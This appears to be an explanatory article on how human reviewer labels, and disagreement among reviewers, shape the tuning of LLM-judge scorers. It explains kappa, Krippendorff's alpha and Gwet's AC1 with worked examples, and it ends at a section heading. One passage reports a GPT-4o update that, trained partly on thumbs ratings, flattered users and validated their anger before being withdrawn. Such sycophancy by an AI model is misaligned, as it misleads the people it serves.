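# Reviewer disagreement and bias in the human labels used to tune automated quality scorers

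## What are reviewer labels, and how do they tune an automated scorer?

An automated quality scorer rates the outputs of other software or marks them pass or fail. Companies use scorers on chatbot answers, summaries, code and advertising copy, usually because there is far more text than people could read. Many scorers are language models that receive a written rubric and an output, and return a verdict. Researchers call these LLM judges.

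Developers check and adjust an automated scorer against labels from human reviewers, whom studies also call raters, annotators or labellers. The reviewers read a sample of outputs and approve or reject each one. If the scorer's verdicts differ too much from these labels, the developer changes the scorer. But two reviewers with the same rubric can reach opposite decisions on the same answer, and some reject far more than their colleagues do, so the finished scorer depends partly on who did the labelling.

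### From a reviewer's screen to a changed scorer

*Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide for web developers, illustrates the usual process with an example app that writes company mottos. For a sports brand called Kinetica, the app writes "Unlock your kinetic potential." A brand designer reads the company description and the motto, marks the motto PASS, and writes a short rationale, explaining that the word "kinetic" ties the brand to physical energy and that the tone suits competitive runners.

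Two more designers label the same motto, along with 30 to 50 other samples, and the developer measures how often the three agree. If they agree too rarely, the developer reads the rationales for the disputed samples, rewrites the rubric to cover those cases, and repeats the process. The majority vote on each sample then becomes its reference label, which the developer treats as correct when checking the scorer. The reference label doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

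Suppose the scorer fails the Kinetica motto. The developer reads the scorer's stated reasons, finds, say, that it penalised wordplay on the company's name, and adds an instruction permitting such wordplay. From the next run onward, that instruction applies to every motto, including thousands that no designer will see. A final check uses only 15 to 20 fresh samples with expert labels. With 20 samples, one changed verdict moves the score by five percentage points.

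Teams differ in when they write criteria and how they arrive at reference labels. In Yan's *AlignEval*, an app for building scorers, users label outputs pass or fail before they write any criteria, whereas the Chrome guide has experts agree on a rubric first. Reference labels can also come from one expert, or from discussion. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes raters of software patches who labelled first and then reached a consensus through discussion. The researchers measured agreement on the labels from before the discussion, which is the right point to measure it, since raters who have just reached a consensus will naturally agree.

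### The two-by-two table

A scorer can approve or reject an answer that is either truly acceptable or not, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 are truly acceptable and 200 are not. A scorer approves 90% of the acceptable answers and 20% of the unacceptable ones.

| | Truly acceptable | Truly unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer approves | 720 | 40 | 760 |
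| Scorer rejects | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs that are truly acceptable, here 80%. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the scorer approves, here 720 out of 800, or 90%. The false-approval rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it approves, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Many papers report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-approval rate.

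Two reviewers label the same 1,000 answers. One is lenient and the other harsh.

| | Sensitivity | False-approval rate | Acceptable answers approved | Unacceptable answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 95% | 50% | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Harsh reviewer | 80% | 10% | 640 | 20 | 660 |
| Scorer | 90% | 20% | 720 | 40 | 760 |

We need both rates to describe a reviewer, because overall accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are acceptable. The lenient reviewer is right on 86% of these answers and the harsh one on 82%. If only half the answers were acceptable, the lenient reviewer would be right 72.5% of the time and the harsh one 85%.

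The example also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among answers of the same true quality, one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's. The lenient reviewer wrongly rejects 40 acceptable answers. Under this assumption, the harsh reviewer rejects 20% of those 40, or eight, which is the same rate at which that reviewer rejects the other 760 acceptable answers. The assumption is convenient, but real reviewers tend to make errors on the same confusing outputs, which would make the overlap larger.

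A bigger simplification is that the example gives the correct verdicts. Real reviewers' error rates are rarely known, because measuring them would require verdicts more reliable than the reviewers' own. In practice, the table's columns hold reference labels instead of true ones.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) gives a real table of this sort. A merge conflict arises when two programmers edit the same lines in incompatible ways. Shen ran a language-model scorer on 292 human-labeled resolutions produced by older merge tools. The scorer approved 117 of the 181 that humans had found acceptable, a sensitivity of 64.6%, and none of the 111 that humans had rejected. Shen concludes that the scorer's approvals are trustworthy and that any success rate based on them is a lower bound.

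The scorer made no false approvals in 111 cases, but its true false-approval rate could still be nearly 3%. Those cases also covered only one kind of output, and the result did not fully hold when Shen tested resolutions written by language models. Of the five that failed a mechanical check for valid code, the scorer approved four.

Sources also differ in which verdict they count as "positive", which matters when comparing their metrics. Chrome for Developers treats FAIL as the positive class, so its "recall" is the share of bad outputs that the scorer catches, the same measure as specificity above.

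### Measuring the scorer's error rates

The plainest use of labels is to estimate the scorer's two rates and correct its totals. In the example the scorer approves 76% of answers although 80% are acceptable. The gap follows from the rates:

approval share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-approval rate

0.76 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2

Turning the equation round recovers the truth from the scorer's raw output:

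prevalence = (approval share − false-approval rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-approval rate)

0.80 = (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1970s work on imperfect screening tests. They estimate the two rates from a calibration set of outputs labelled by both humans and the scorer. For a scorer with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-approval rate that approves 30% of outputs, it takes about 200 calibration labels to bring the 95% confidence interval below ten percentage points, even if the scorer can rate unlimited outputs.

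The method assumes, as Lee and colleagues state in a footnote, that human disagreement is either absent or already resolved by a fixed protocol, and that the human label is the truth. That assumption fails for at least one of the lenient and harsh reviewers above.

### Moving the pass threshold

Many scorers return a number, and the developer sets the minimum score an output needs to pass. Lowering this threshold approves more acceptable outputs but also more unacceptable ones, so sensitivity and the false-approval rate both rise. Developers use human labels to decide where to set the threshold.

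Automated scorers badly need tuning against reviewer labels. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 scorer configurations with the ratings of workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. The workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. They passed 61.1% of the responses, while the scorers' pass rates on the same responses, with the same cut-off, ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Most of the scorers still predicted which of two responses a worker preferred better than chance by a fair margin.

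Recalibrating against worker labels corrected the overall pass rate to within 0.1 percentage points. But a constant that did not depend on the scorer did about as well, so a matching pass rate is weak evidence that individual verdicts are right. Each response had only one worker's rating, so when a worker and a scorer disagreed, Lyu and Thompson could not tell which was wrong.

A threshold can also determine whether the scorer gives a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled data to set a limit on the scorer's uncertainty, chosen to cap the error rate among the verdicts it gives. If the uncertainty is above the limit, the system searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it sends the output to a human.

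### Revising the prompt or the examples

A language-model scorer can change without any retraining, because its behaviour depends on the rubric and examples in its prompt. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, document one such revision closely. They were building an AI facilitator for group conversations and needed a scorer to say which of two possible interventions was better. (The labels were therefore preferences between two options, though the procedure works the same way for approvals and rejections.)

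Their first rubric agreed poorly with people, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.29. When the team used this scorer to improve the facilitator, the facilitator acquired a rule to intervene once every fixed number of turns, which no human reviewer had endorsed.

The team drew 50 moments from real conversations and recruited 20 reviewers, who each judged ten, giving every moment four votes. An option with three or more votes became the reference label, and a two-two split counted as a tie. The researchers went through the agreements and disagreements and noticed that reviewers first assessed the state of the conversation, then asked whether an intervention suited it. The original rubric did not include that first step. The new one required the scorer to classify the conversation as productive, confused, stalled or one of three other states, and to quote its evidence,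 before looking at either option. It also capped the marks for particular faults, such as misdescribing the discussion.

Kappa rose to 0.70. The scorer matched the reference label on 40 of the 50 moments, and all ten misses were on moments where the reviewers split two-two. The 0.70 probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because it comes from the same 50 moments that guided the rewrite.

Commercial and academic tools now automate parts of this loop. LangChain, which makes software for language-model applications, inserts reviewers' corrections into the scorer's prompt as worked examples. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes the same technique with a sensible safeguard, which is that the tool withholds any correction of the output being rated.

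*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested on three benchmarks whether a team could skip the human labels and instead clarify the wording that makes several scorers disagree. This increased the scorers' agreement with each other but not with people.

### Training a reward model

Developers can also use labels to train a model's weights. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. Developers then train another model to produce responses that score highly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the human feedback used to train a reward model may be a yes-or-no rating or a choice between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from unrelated conversations could rank different responses to the same prompt.

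Reviewers' habits can affect the product itself when their ratings are used to train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. A trial with a small group of users had produced good results, but it also used thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in them.

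### Three sources of disagreement

Severity is a reviewer's tendency to reject more than others would on the same outputs, and leniency is the opposite. The harsh reviewer in the example approves 200 fewer answers than the lenient one. Because both saw the same 1,000 answers, the gap reflects a difference between the reviewers. If they had seen different answers, the gap might have reflected only differences in the answers.

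Reviewers also react differently to particular kinds of output. One may be strict about unsupported facts and relaxed about tone, while a colleague is the reverse. The two could approve the same share of outputs overall but often disagree about which ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found that of 15 people who had rated summaries for OpenAI, three were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. A person's severity also varied with which model had written the summary, though some of that variation may be noise because many of the estimates for single models rest on few ratings.

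The same reviewer may also label the same sample differently on different occasions. Someone who is tired or distracted may reject on Friday what they approved on Monday. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the samples a week later, without seeing the earlier answers. In a set of 50, that means five samples, which is enough to detect only a very unstable rubric.

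In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated the size of some of these differences. In their dataset, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another. Two months later, the same annotators assessed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own. The researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error and found that errors varied most between items. The odds of an error roughly doubled for an item one standard deviation harder than average. A difference of one standard deviation between annotators raised the odds by about 35%, and the same difference between rounds of labelling raised them by about 25%. The figure for annotators is imprecise because there were only four.

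The ranking reversed when Chew and colleagues counted as errors only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected. Differences between annotators then dominated, and differences between items almost vanished. How much of the disagreement is attributed to reviewers therefore depends on which label is treated as correct. Separating the reviewers' effects also requires several reviewers on the same outputs to measure severity, many outputs of each kind to detect reactions to particular kinds, and repeat labels to detect change over time. A calibration set with one vote per output has no overlap or repetition, so a rejection could come from a reviewer's severity, a reaction to that kind of output, a change over time, or a bad answer.

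## How do Cohen's kappa and related statistics measure agreement?

When two reviewers label the same outputs, the simplest measure of their agreement is the share of labels that match. The lenient and harsh reviewers in the running example divide the 1,000 answers like this:

| | Harsh reviewer approves | Harsh reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer approves | 618 | 242 | 860 |
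| Lenient reviewer rejects | 42 | 98 | 140 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Of the 618 answers that both reviewers approve, 608 are acceptable (80% of the 760 that the lenient reviewer approves) and 10 are unacceptable (10% of 100).

The two reviewers agree on 716 answers, or 71.6%, but they would match on some answers even if both labeled at random. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw agreement is hard to compare across studies. First, chance matches are more common when there are fewer labels. Two people picking at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, chance matches are more common when one label dominates. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree on 90.5% of them.

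### Deriving kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance agreement in 1960. Suppose each reviewer kept their own approval rate but approved answers at random. The lenient reviewer would approve 86% and the harsh one 66%, so both would approve 0.86 × 0.66, or 56.76% of answers, and both would reject 0.14 × 0.34, or 4.76%. The expected agreement is the sum, 61.52%.

Perfect agreement would be 38.5 percentage points above that level. The reviewers' actual agreement is 10.1 points above it. Cohen's kappa is the second figure as a fraction of the first:

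kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

0.26 = (0.716 − 0.615) ÷ (1 − 0.615)

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Kappa's baseline assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are unrelated across all answers, which differs from conditional independence. In the example, the reviewers' errors are unrelated among answers of the same quality, but their verdicts are still linked because both approve good answers more often than bad ones. All the agreement above chance here therefore comes from the quality of the answers.

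With real reviewers, it could come from anything that sways both of them, such as a preference for long answers. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and agree while both are wrong. Reviewers who are usually right can also have a low kappa. These two are right on 86% and 82% of the answers, but their kappa is only 0.26.

### Other models of chance

Scott's pi, which is five years older than kappa, calculates expected agreement from the two reviewers' pooled approval rate. In the example, that rate is 76%, so expected agreement is 0.76² + 0.24², or 63.5%, and pi is 0.22. Pi never exceeds kappa, and the two are equal only when both reviewers approve the same share.

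The difference between pi and kappa matters when one reviewer is harsher than another. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement uses each reviewer's own approval rate, and for a given pooled rate, the estimate is lower when the two rates differ. So if the number of matches is also the same, kappa is higher for a harsh and a lenient reviewer than for two reviewers with equal rates. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), objected to kappa for this reason. He argued that reviewers should be interchangeable and that a difference in their approval rates is itself a form of disagreement. Other researchers recommend publishing both statistics. Pi seems the better fit when any reviewer might label any output, because the developer then needs to know how much a label depends on who gave it.

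A third statistic, S, assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. Expected agreement is then 50%, and S is 0.43, nearly double pi, from the same 716 matches. Adding a label that nobody uses raises S, a criticism that Artstein and Poesio trace back to Scott. If the form in the example had offered a third option, "undecided", that neither reviewer ever picked, S would be 0.57.

### More reviewers, missing labels and graded scores

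Cohen's kappa handles two reviewers who both label every output. Its relatives cover other designs:

| Statistic | Reviewers | Suitable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi | Two, both labelling every output | Unordered categories, including approve or reject |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, with the same number of labels on each output | Unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Categories, ordered ratings or numbers |
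| Weighted kappa | Two, both labelling every output | Ordered ratings |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores |

Fleiss' kappa counts the pairs of raters who agree. When three designers judge a motto, all three pairs agree if the vote is unanimous, and one pair agrees if it splits two to one. Suppose they judge 50 mottos, unanimously approving 30, unanimously rejecting 10, and splitting on the other 10, with a majority in favour of five and against five. Observed agreement is (40 + 10 × ⅓) ÷ 50, or 86.7%. The designers gave 105 approvals out of 150 labels, a pooled rate of 70%, so expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Fleiss' kappa is then 0.68. Despite its name, the statistic generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it calculates expected agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

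Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

In the example, the reviewers disagree on 28.4% of answers, and the pooled labels give an expected chance disagreement of 36.5%, so alpha is 0.22, the same as pi to two decimal places. The two differ here only by a small-sample correction, but alpha also works when some outputs have more labels than others, such as five on one and two on the next. Outputs with a single label don't contribute to alpha, so it can't be calculated for a calibration set with one vote per output. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends alpha as the standard measure, largely because it covers so many study designs.

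Missing labels can still distort alpha. If a team asks for a second opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure, the outputs with two labels will be harder to judge than the rest, and alpha will understate agreement on the whole set.

Weighted kappa is for ordered ratings, where some disagreements are worse than others. On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa counts a 1 against a 2 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by a penalty, in both the observed and the expected counts:

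weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of observed penalties ÷ sum of expected penalties)

With linear weights, the second disagreement counts four times as much as the first, and with quadratic weights it counts 16 times as much. Approve-or-reject labels can disagree by only one distance, so weighting has no effect on them.

Weighted kappa can mislead developers who convert ratings into verdicts. In the workplace study by Lyu and Thompson, a rating of 7 out of 9 was a pass. If one reviewer gave a 6 and another gave a 7, their ratings would be only one point apart, but their verdicts would be opposite. Reviewers can therefore have a high weighted kappa on their ratings and still often disagree about what should pass.

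The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores and measures how much of their variation comes from real differences between outputs. Its two main versions differ in whether they count one reviewer being harsher than another as error. Suppose one reviewer scores three answers 3, 5 and 7, and another scores them 2, 4 and 6. The consistency version is 1, because both reviewers rank and space the answers identically. The absolute-agreement version is 0.89, because it also counts the second reviewer's lower scoring as error.

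Consistency may be enough for ranking products, but a pass mark calls for the absolute version. With a pass mark of 5, the first reviewer passes two answers and the second passes one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, notes that kappa with quadratic weights estimates an intraclass correlation, so the two usually give similar results on the same ratings.

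### What counts as good agreement

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0 | Poor |

Landis and Koch offered the scale as a set of benchmarks for discussing one example, and called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". The example was an older dataset they were reanalysing, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists put 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients in the same class, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch gave no evidence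 that, say, 0.61 was enough for any particular use.

A large part of that disagreement also came from a difference in the raters' severity, which the word "fair" doesn't show. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of the Winnipeg patients, and the New Orleans neurologist in 44 of them.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. Researchers who follow them rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. The 0.8 cut-off comes from a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when the coding is less reliable than that. This is at least a reason for the cut-off, but it applies to researchers testing whether variables are related, which is a different problem from tuning a scorer.

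The conventions also conflict. Landis and Koch call a kappa of 0.26 "fair", while Joseph Fleiss, who devised Fleiss' kappa, rated anything below 0.40 as poor in a 1981 textbook. The 0.70 that Liu and colleagues reached with their rewritten rubric is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under another convention. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* more usefully advises that the level required depends on what the labels are for. A team screening medical advice should require higher agreement than one sorting mottos, but no general table can specify how much higher.

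### Five names for one number

Papers on automated scorers often report several statistics side by side. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 such papers and found that the choice of statistic mostly followed the kind of verdict. Papers with graded scores tended to report correlations, and papers with binary or pairwise verdicts tended to report accuracy, win rates or kappa. The papers differed in how they handled ties, invalid outputs and refusals, and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

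Rao and Callison-Burch also show that five common statistics are always identical on approve-or-reject labels: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's correlation corrected for ties, the phi coefficient, and the Matthews correlation coefficient. All five are undefined when someone approves everything or rejects everything.

In the running example, phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0, and the Matthews coefficient has the same formula. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. With only two labels, all the rejections share one rank and all the approvals share a higher one, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order. This doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so Spearman's correlation equals phi.

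Kendall's correlation compares pairs of answers. A pair counts in favour of agreement if both reviewers approve one answer and both reject the other, which gives 618 × 98, or 60,564 pairs. It counts against agreement if each reviewer approves the answer that the other rejects, which gives 242 × 42, or 10,164 pairs. Dividing the difference, 50,400, by the correction for ties gives 0.31, which is also the value of phi.

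A paper that reports all five statistics on binary labels therefore reports the same result five times. Rao and Callison-Burch are right to warn against this, but none of the surveyed papers clearly does it. They classed only three of the 24 papers as mainly binary, and the papers that list several correlations together generally do so for graded scores, where the statistics can differ.

### Why kappa is lower than phi

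Kappa adds something to phi because the two statistics divide the same difference, 50,400, by different averages of two products. The first product is the lenient reviewer's approvals times the harsh reviewer's rejections, 860 × 340 = 292,400. The second is the harsh reviewer's approvals times the lenient reviewer's rejections, 660 × 140 = 92,400.

phi = 50,400 ÷ √(292,400 × 92,400) = 0.31

kappa = 50,400 ÷ ((292,400 + 92,400) ÷ 2) = 0.26

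Phi uses the geometric mean and kappa the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is always at least as large, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. Kappa and phi are equal only when both reviewers approve the same share of answers or when both statistics are zero.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reading the gap between phi and kappa as a sign that a scorer's approval rate has drifted from the human one. The gap is rather insensitive, though. In one of their examples, approval rates of 50% and 60% give a kappa of 0.400 and a phi of 0.408. Even the 20-point difference between the lenient and harsh reviewers gives a phi of 0.31 and a kappa of 0.26. Differing approval rates can also lower phi itself. If the harsh reviewer approved 660 answers and the lenient reviewer approved all of those plus 200 more, they would differ only in how high a standard they applied, yet phi would be 0.56 and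 kappa 0.48. The two approval rates, 86% and 66%, are easier to interpret than any of these figures.

Neither statistic shows which reviewer is harsher. Swapping the 242 and the 42 in the table would make the other reviewer the harsher one but leave kappa, phi and raw agreement unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want papers to report all four counts, so that readers can calculate every statistic in this section that applies to two raters and binary labels.

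### When someone declines to judge

Reviewers and scorers sometimes answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch observe that a scorer usually does this because the output lacks the necessary evidence, whereas a person usually does it because the criterion is unclear. They show three ways to treat these answers, using a table of 100 items in which the human and the scorer each decline to judge 20.

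| Treatment | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop any item that either declined to judge | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count "cannot assess" as a rejection | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The kappas are close together here, but they measure different things. Dropping items limits the measure to cases that both judged. These are often the easier ones, so a scorer could improve its result by declining to judge difficult ones. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of items that received a verdict, next to the agreement on those items.

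Counting "cannot assess" as a rejection makes sense if the product will withhold such outputs, but it hides the difference between a bad answer and an unclear one. Keeping "cannot assess" as a third label tests whether the human and the scorer give it to the same items. With three labels, however, the five statistics are no longer equivalent. A correlation needs a numerical value for "cannot assess", and no value between approval and rejection is an obvious choice.

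### Combining several criteria

Many rubrics ask for a separate verdict on each criterion, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, and researchers can combine the results in more than one way. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. In it, 80% of outputs meet the first criterion, and raters agree on it well, with a kappa of 0.9. Only 5% of outputs meet the second, and its kappa is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions into one table gives a kappa of about 0.85. Researchers can also turn each output's verdicts into one overall pass or fail and calculate kappa on that, but the result then depends on how the rubric weighs the criteria.

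Pooling decisions across criteria can badly inflate kappa. Suppose two raters ignore the outputs and approve at random, 80% of the time on the first criterion and 5% on the second. Kappa on each criterion is zero. They still match on 68% of the first set of decisions and 90.5% of the second, an average of 79%. In the pooled table, each rater approves 42.5% of the time, which implies an expected agreement of only 51%. The pooled kappa is therefore 0.58, close to "substantial", although the raters know only that one criterion is usually met and the other usually isn't. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion avoids this problem.

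Rao and Callison-Burch end with an 11-point checklist of what papers should report, including the four counts, the coverage, the kind of verdict, the treatment of ties and abstentions, and how they combined the criteria. For a panel of scorers, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend one agreement statistic and a separate table of counts for each scorer. Reporting both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha is pointless on complete binary labels, because they differ by only about 0.001 for three raters and 100 items at a typical level of agreement. The checklist depends on the human labels being reliable, an assumption that Rao and Callison-Burch call "tenuous" for subjective tasks.

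### How uncertain is kappa?

Kappa from a sample of outputs will differ from the kappa for all the outputs the reviewers might have labelled. For the 1,000 answers in the example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.32. The Chrome guide recommends about 50 answers, and for that many in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.52. A team with that result could not tell whether its reviewers agreed moderately or no more than expected by chance.

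The formula is only approximate in small samples, and Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap. In this method, the analyst draws 50 answers at random from the original 50, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then calculates kappa for this new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappa values.

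The bootstrap must draw whole outputs. Suppose the 1,000 decisions in the example were 100 answers, each judged on ten criteria. A reviewer who misreads an answer may get several of its ten verdicts wrong together, so the decisions don't amount to 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where each reviewer gives an answer the same verdict on all ten criteria, there are only 100 pieces of evidence. The proper interval would then be about 0.08 to 0.45, but a bootstrap that drew single decisions would still give roughly 0.20 to 0.32. Drawing whole answers, with all ten verdicts attached, keeps the related errors together and produces the wider interval. If outputs from the same prompt tend to share errors, the analyst should draw whole prompts for the same reason.

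An interval of this kind accounts for uncertainty from the choice of outputs but not from the choice of reviewers. The interval of 0.20 to 0.32 applies only to the lenient and harsh reviewers in the example, and another pair from the same team might have a kappa of 0.5. Estimating how much kappa varies between pairs requires labels from many reviewers, and a panel of three designers has only three pairs to compare.

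## When does an agreement statistic mislead?

Suppose two reviewers label two samples of 100 outputs each. They agree on 90 outputs in each sample, but kappa is 0.80 for one sample and 0.44 for the other.

| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 85 |
| Only A approves | 5 | 5 |
| Only B approves | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
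| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Each reviewer approves half of the balanced sample and 90% of the skewed one, and the two reviewers disagree on 10 out of 100 outputs in both. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. Two people who approved half of the outputs at random would disagree on 50, so kappa for the balanced sample is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. Two people who approved 90% at random would agree on 82 and disagree on only 18, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Kappa for the skewed sample is therefore 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44.

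Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example with 125 people. Two raters both classify 118 people as positive and disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and kappa is −0.02, which indicate agreement slightly worse than chance.

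### Unequal approval rates

The other paradox is that reviewers who apply different standards can have a higher kappa than reviewers who apply similar ones. In both samples below, the reviewers agree on 60 of 100 outputs.

| | Similar approval rates | Unequal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 25 |
| Only A approves | 15 | 35 |
| Only B approves | 25 | 5 |
| Both reject | 15 | 35 |
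| A's approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| B's approval rate | 70% | 30% |
| Expected agreement | 54% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

For a fixed level of agreement, kappa can double when the gap between the reviewers' approval rates widens from 10 points to 30. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, in general, kappa is lower at the same level of agreement when reviewers have more similar approval rates.

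However, the pooled approval rate differs between these two tables, as well as the reviewers' standards. It moves from 65% to 45%, which is closer to half, and that alone would raise kappa. Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the pooled rate alone, rises from 0.12 to 0.19. To isolate the effect of unequal standards, suppose A approves all 45 outputs that B approves and 40 more. The reviewers still agree on 60 outputs and the pooled rate is still 65%, so pi stays at 0.12, but kappa is 0.25.

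Two indices, which Xie (2013) defines in a comparison of agreement measures, separate these effects. The prevalence index is the difference between the numbers of joint approvals and joint rejections, as a share of all outputs. The bias index is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also as a share of all outputs. Kappa depends only on these and raw agreement:

kappa = (2 × agreement − 1 − prevalence index² + bias index²) ÷ (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

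A larger prevalence index lowers kappa, and a larger bias index raises it. With similar approval rates, the prevalence index above is 0.3 and the bias index is 0.1. With unequal rates, the two values are swapped. Training a harsh and a lenient reviewer to apply the same standard could therefore lower kappa if the number of matching labels doesn't increase.

### Prevalence-adjusted kappa

The simplest repair is to set both indices to zero, which leaves

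prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

This amounts to replacing the numbers of joint approvals and joint rejections with their average, and doing the same for the two kinds of disagreement. In the skewed sample, 85 and 5 both become 45, which gives the same counts as the balanced sample and a statistic of 0.80.

The chance model is that both reviewers toss a fair coin for every output, so they would match half the time whatever their approval rates. For approve-or-reject labels, the formula is the same as for the statistic S, and Gwet calls it the G-index. The result is raw agreement on a different scale, where 90% always becomes 0.80 and 95% always becomes 0.90, so reporting both adds no information.

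### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a different model of chance, in which a reviewer gives the right label when they know it and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. A match is due to chance only if at least one of the two reviewers guessed, and in those cases they match half the time. Expected chance agreement is therefore half the probability that at least one reviewer guesses.

Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it from the pooled approval rate, *p*, as 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1 when reviewers approve half the outputs and 0 when they approve all or none. The reasoning is that coin tosses push approvals towards 50%, so if most outputs are truly acceptable, an even split of labels suggests a lot of guessing. Halving the approximation gives

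expected agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In the skewed sample, *p* is 0.9, so expected agreement is 0.18. AC1 then has the same form as kappa:

0.88 = (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18)

On the balanced sample, expected agreement is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For the lenient and harsh reviewers in the running example, AC1 is 0.55, about twice their kappa of 0.26.

Gwet tested the statistics by simulating raters who guess the way the model assumes. With 95% prevalence, 100 items, and two raters who each guessed 5% of the time, kappa was on average 35% below the true value, the G-index was 5% below, and AC1 was less than 1% below. When one rater guessed 20% of the time, kappa was 56% below the true value and AC1 was 1% below.

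### The defence of kappa

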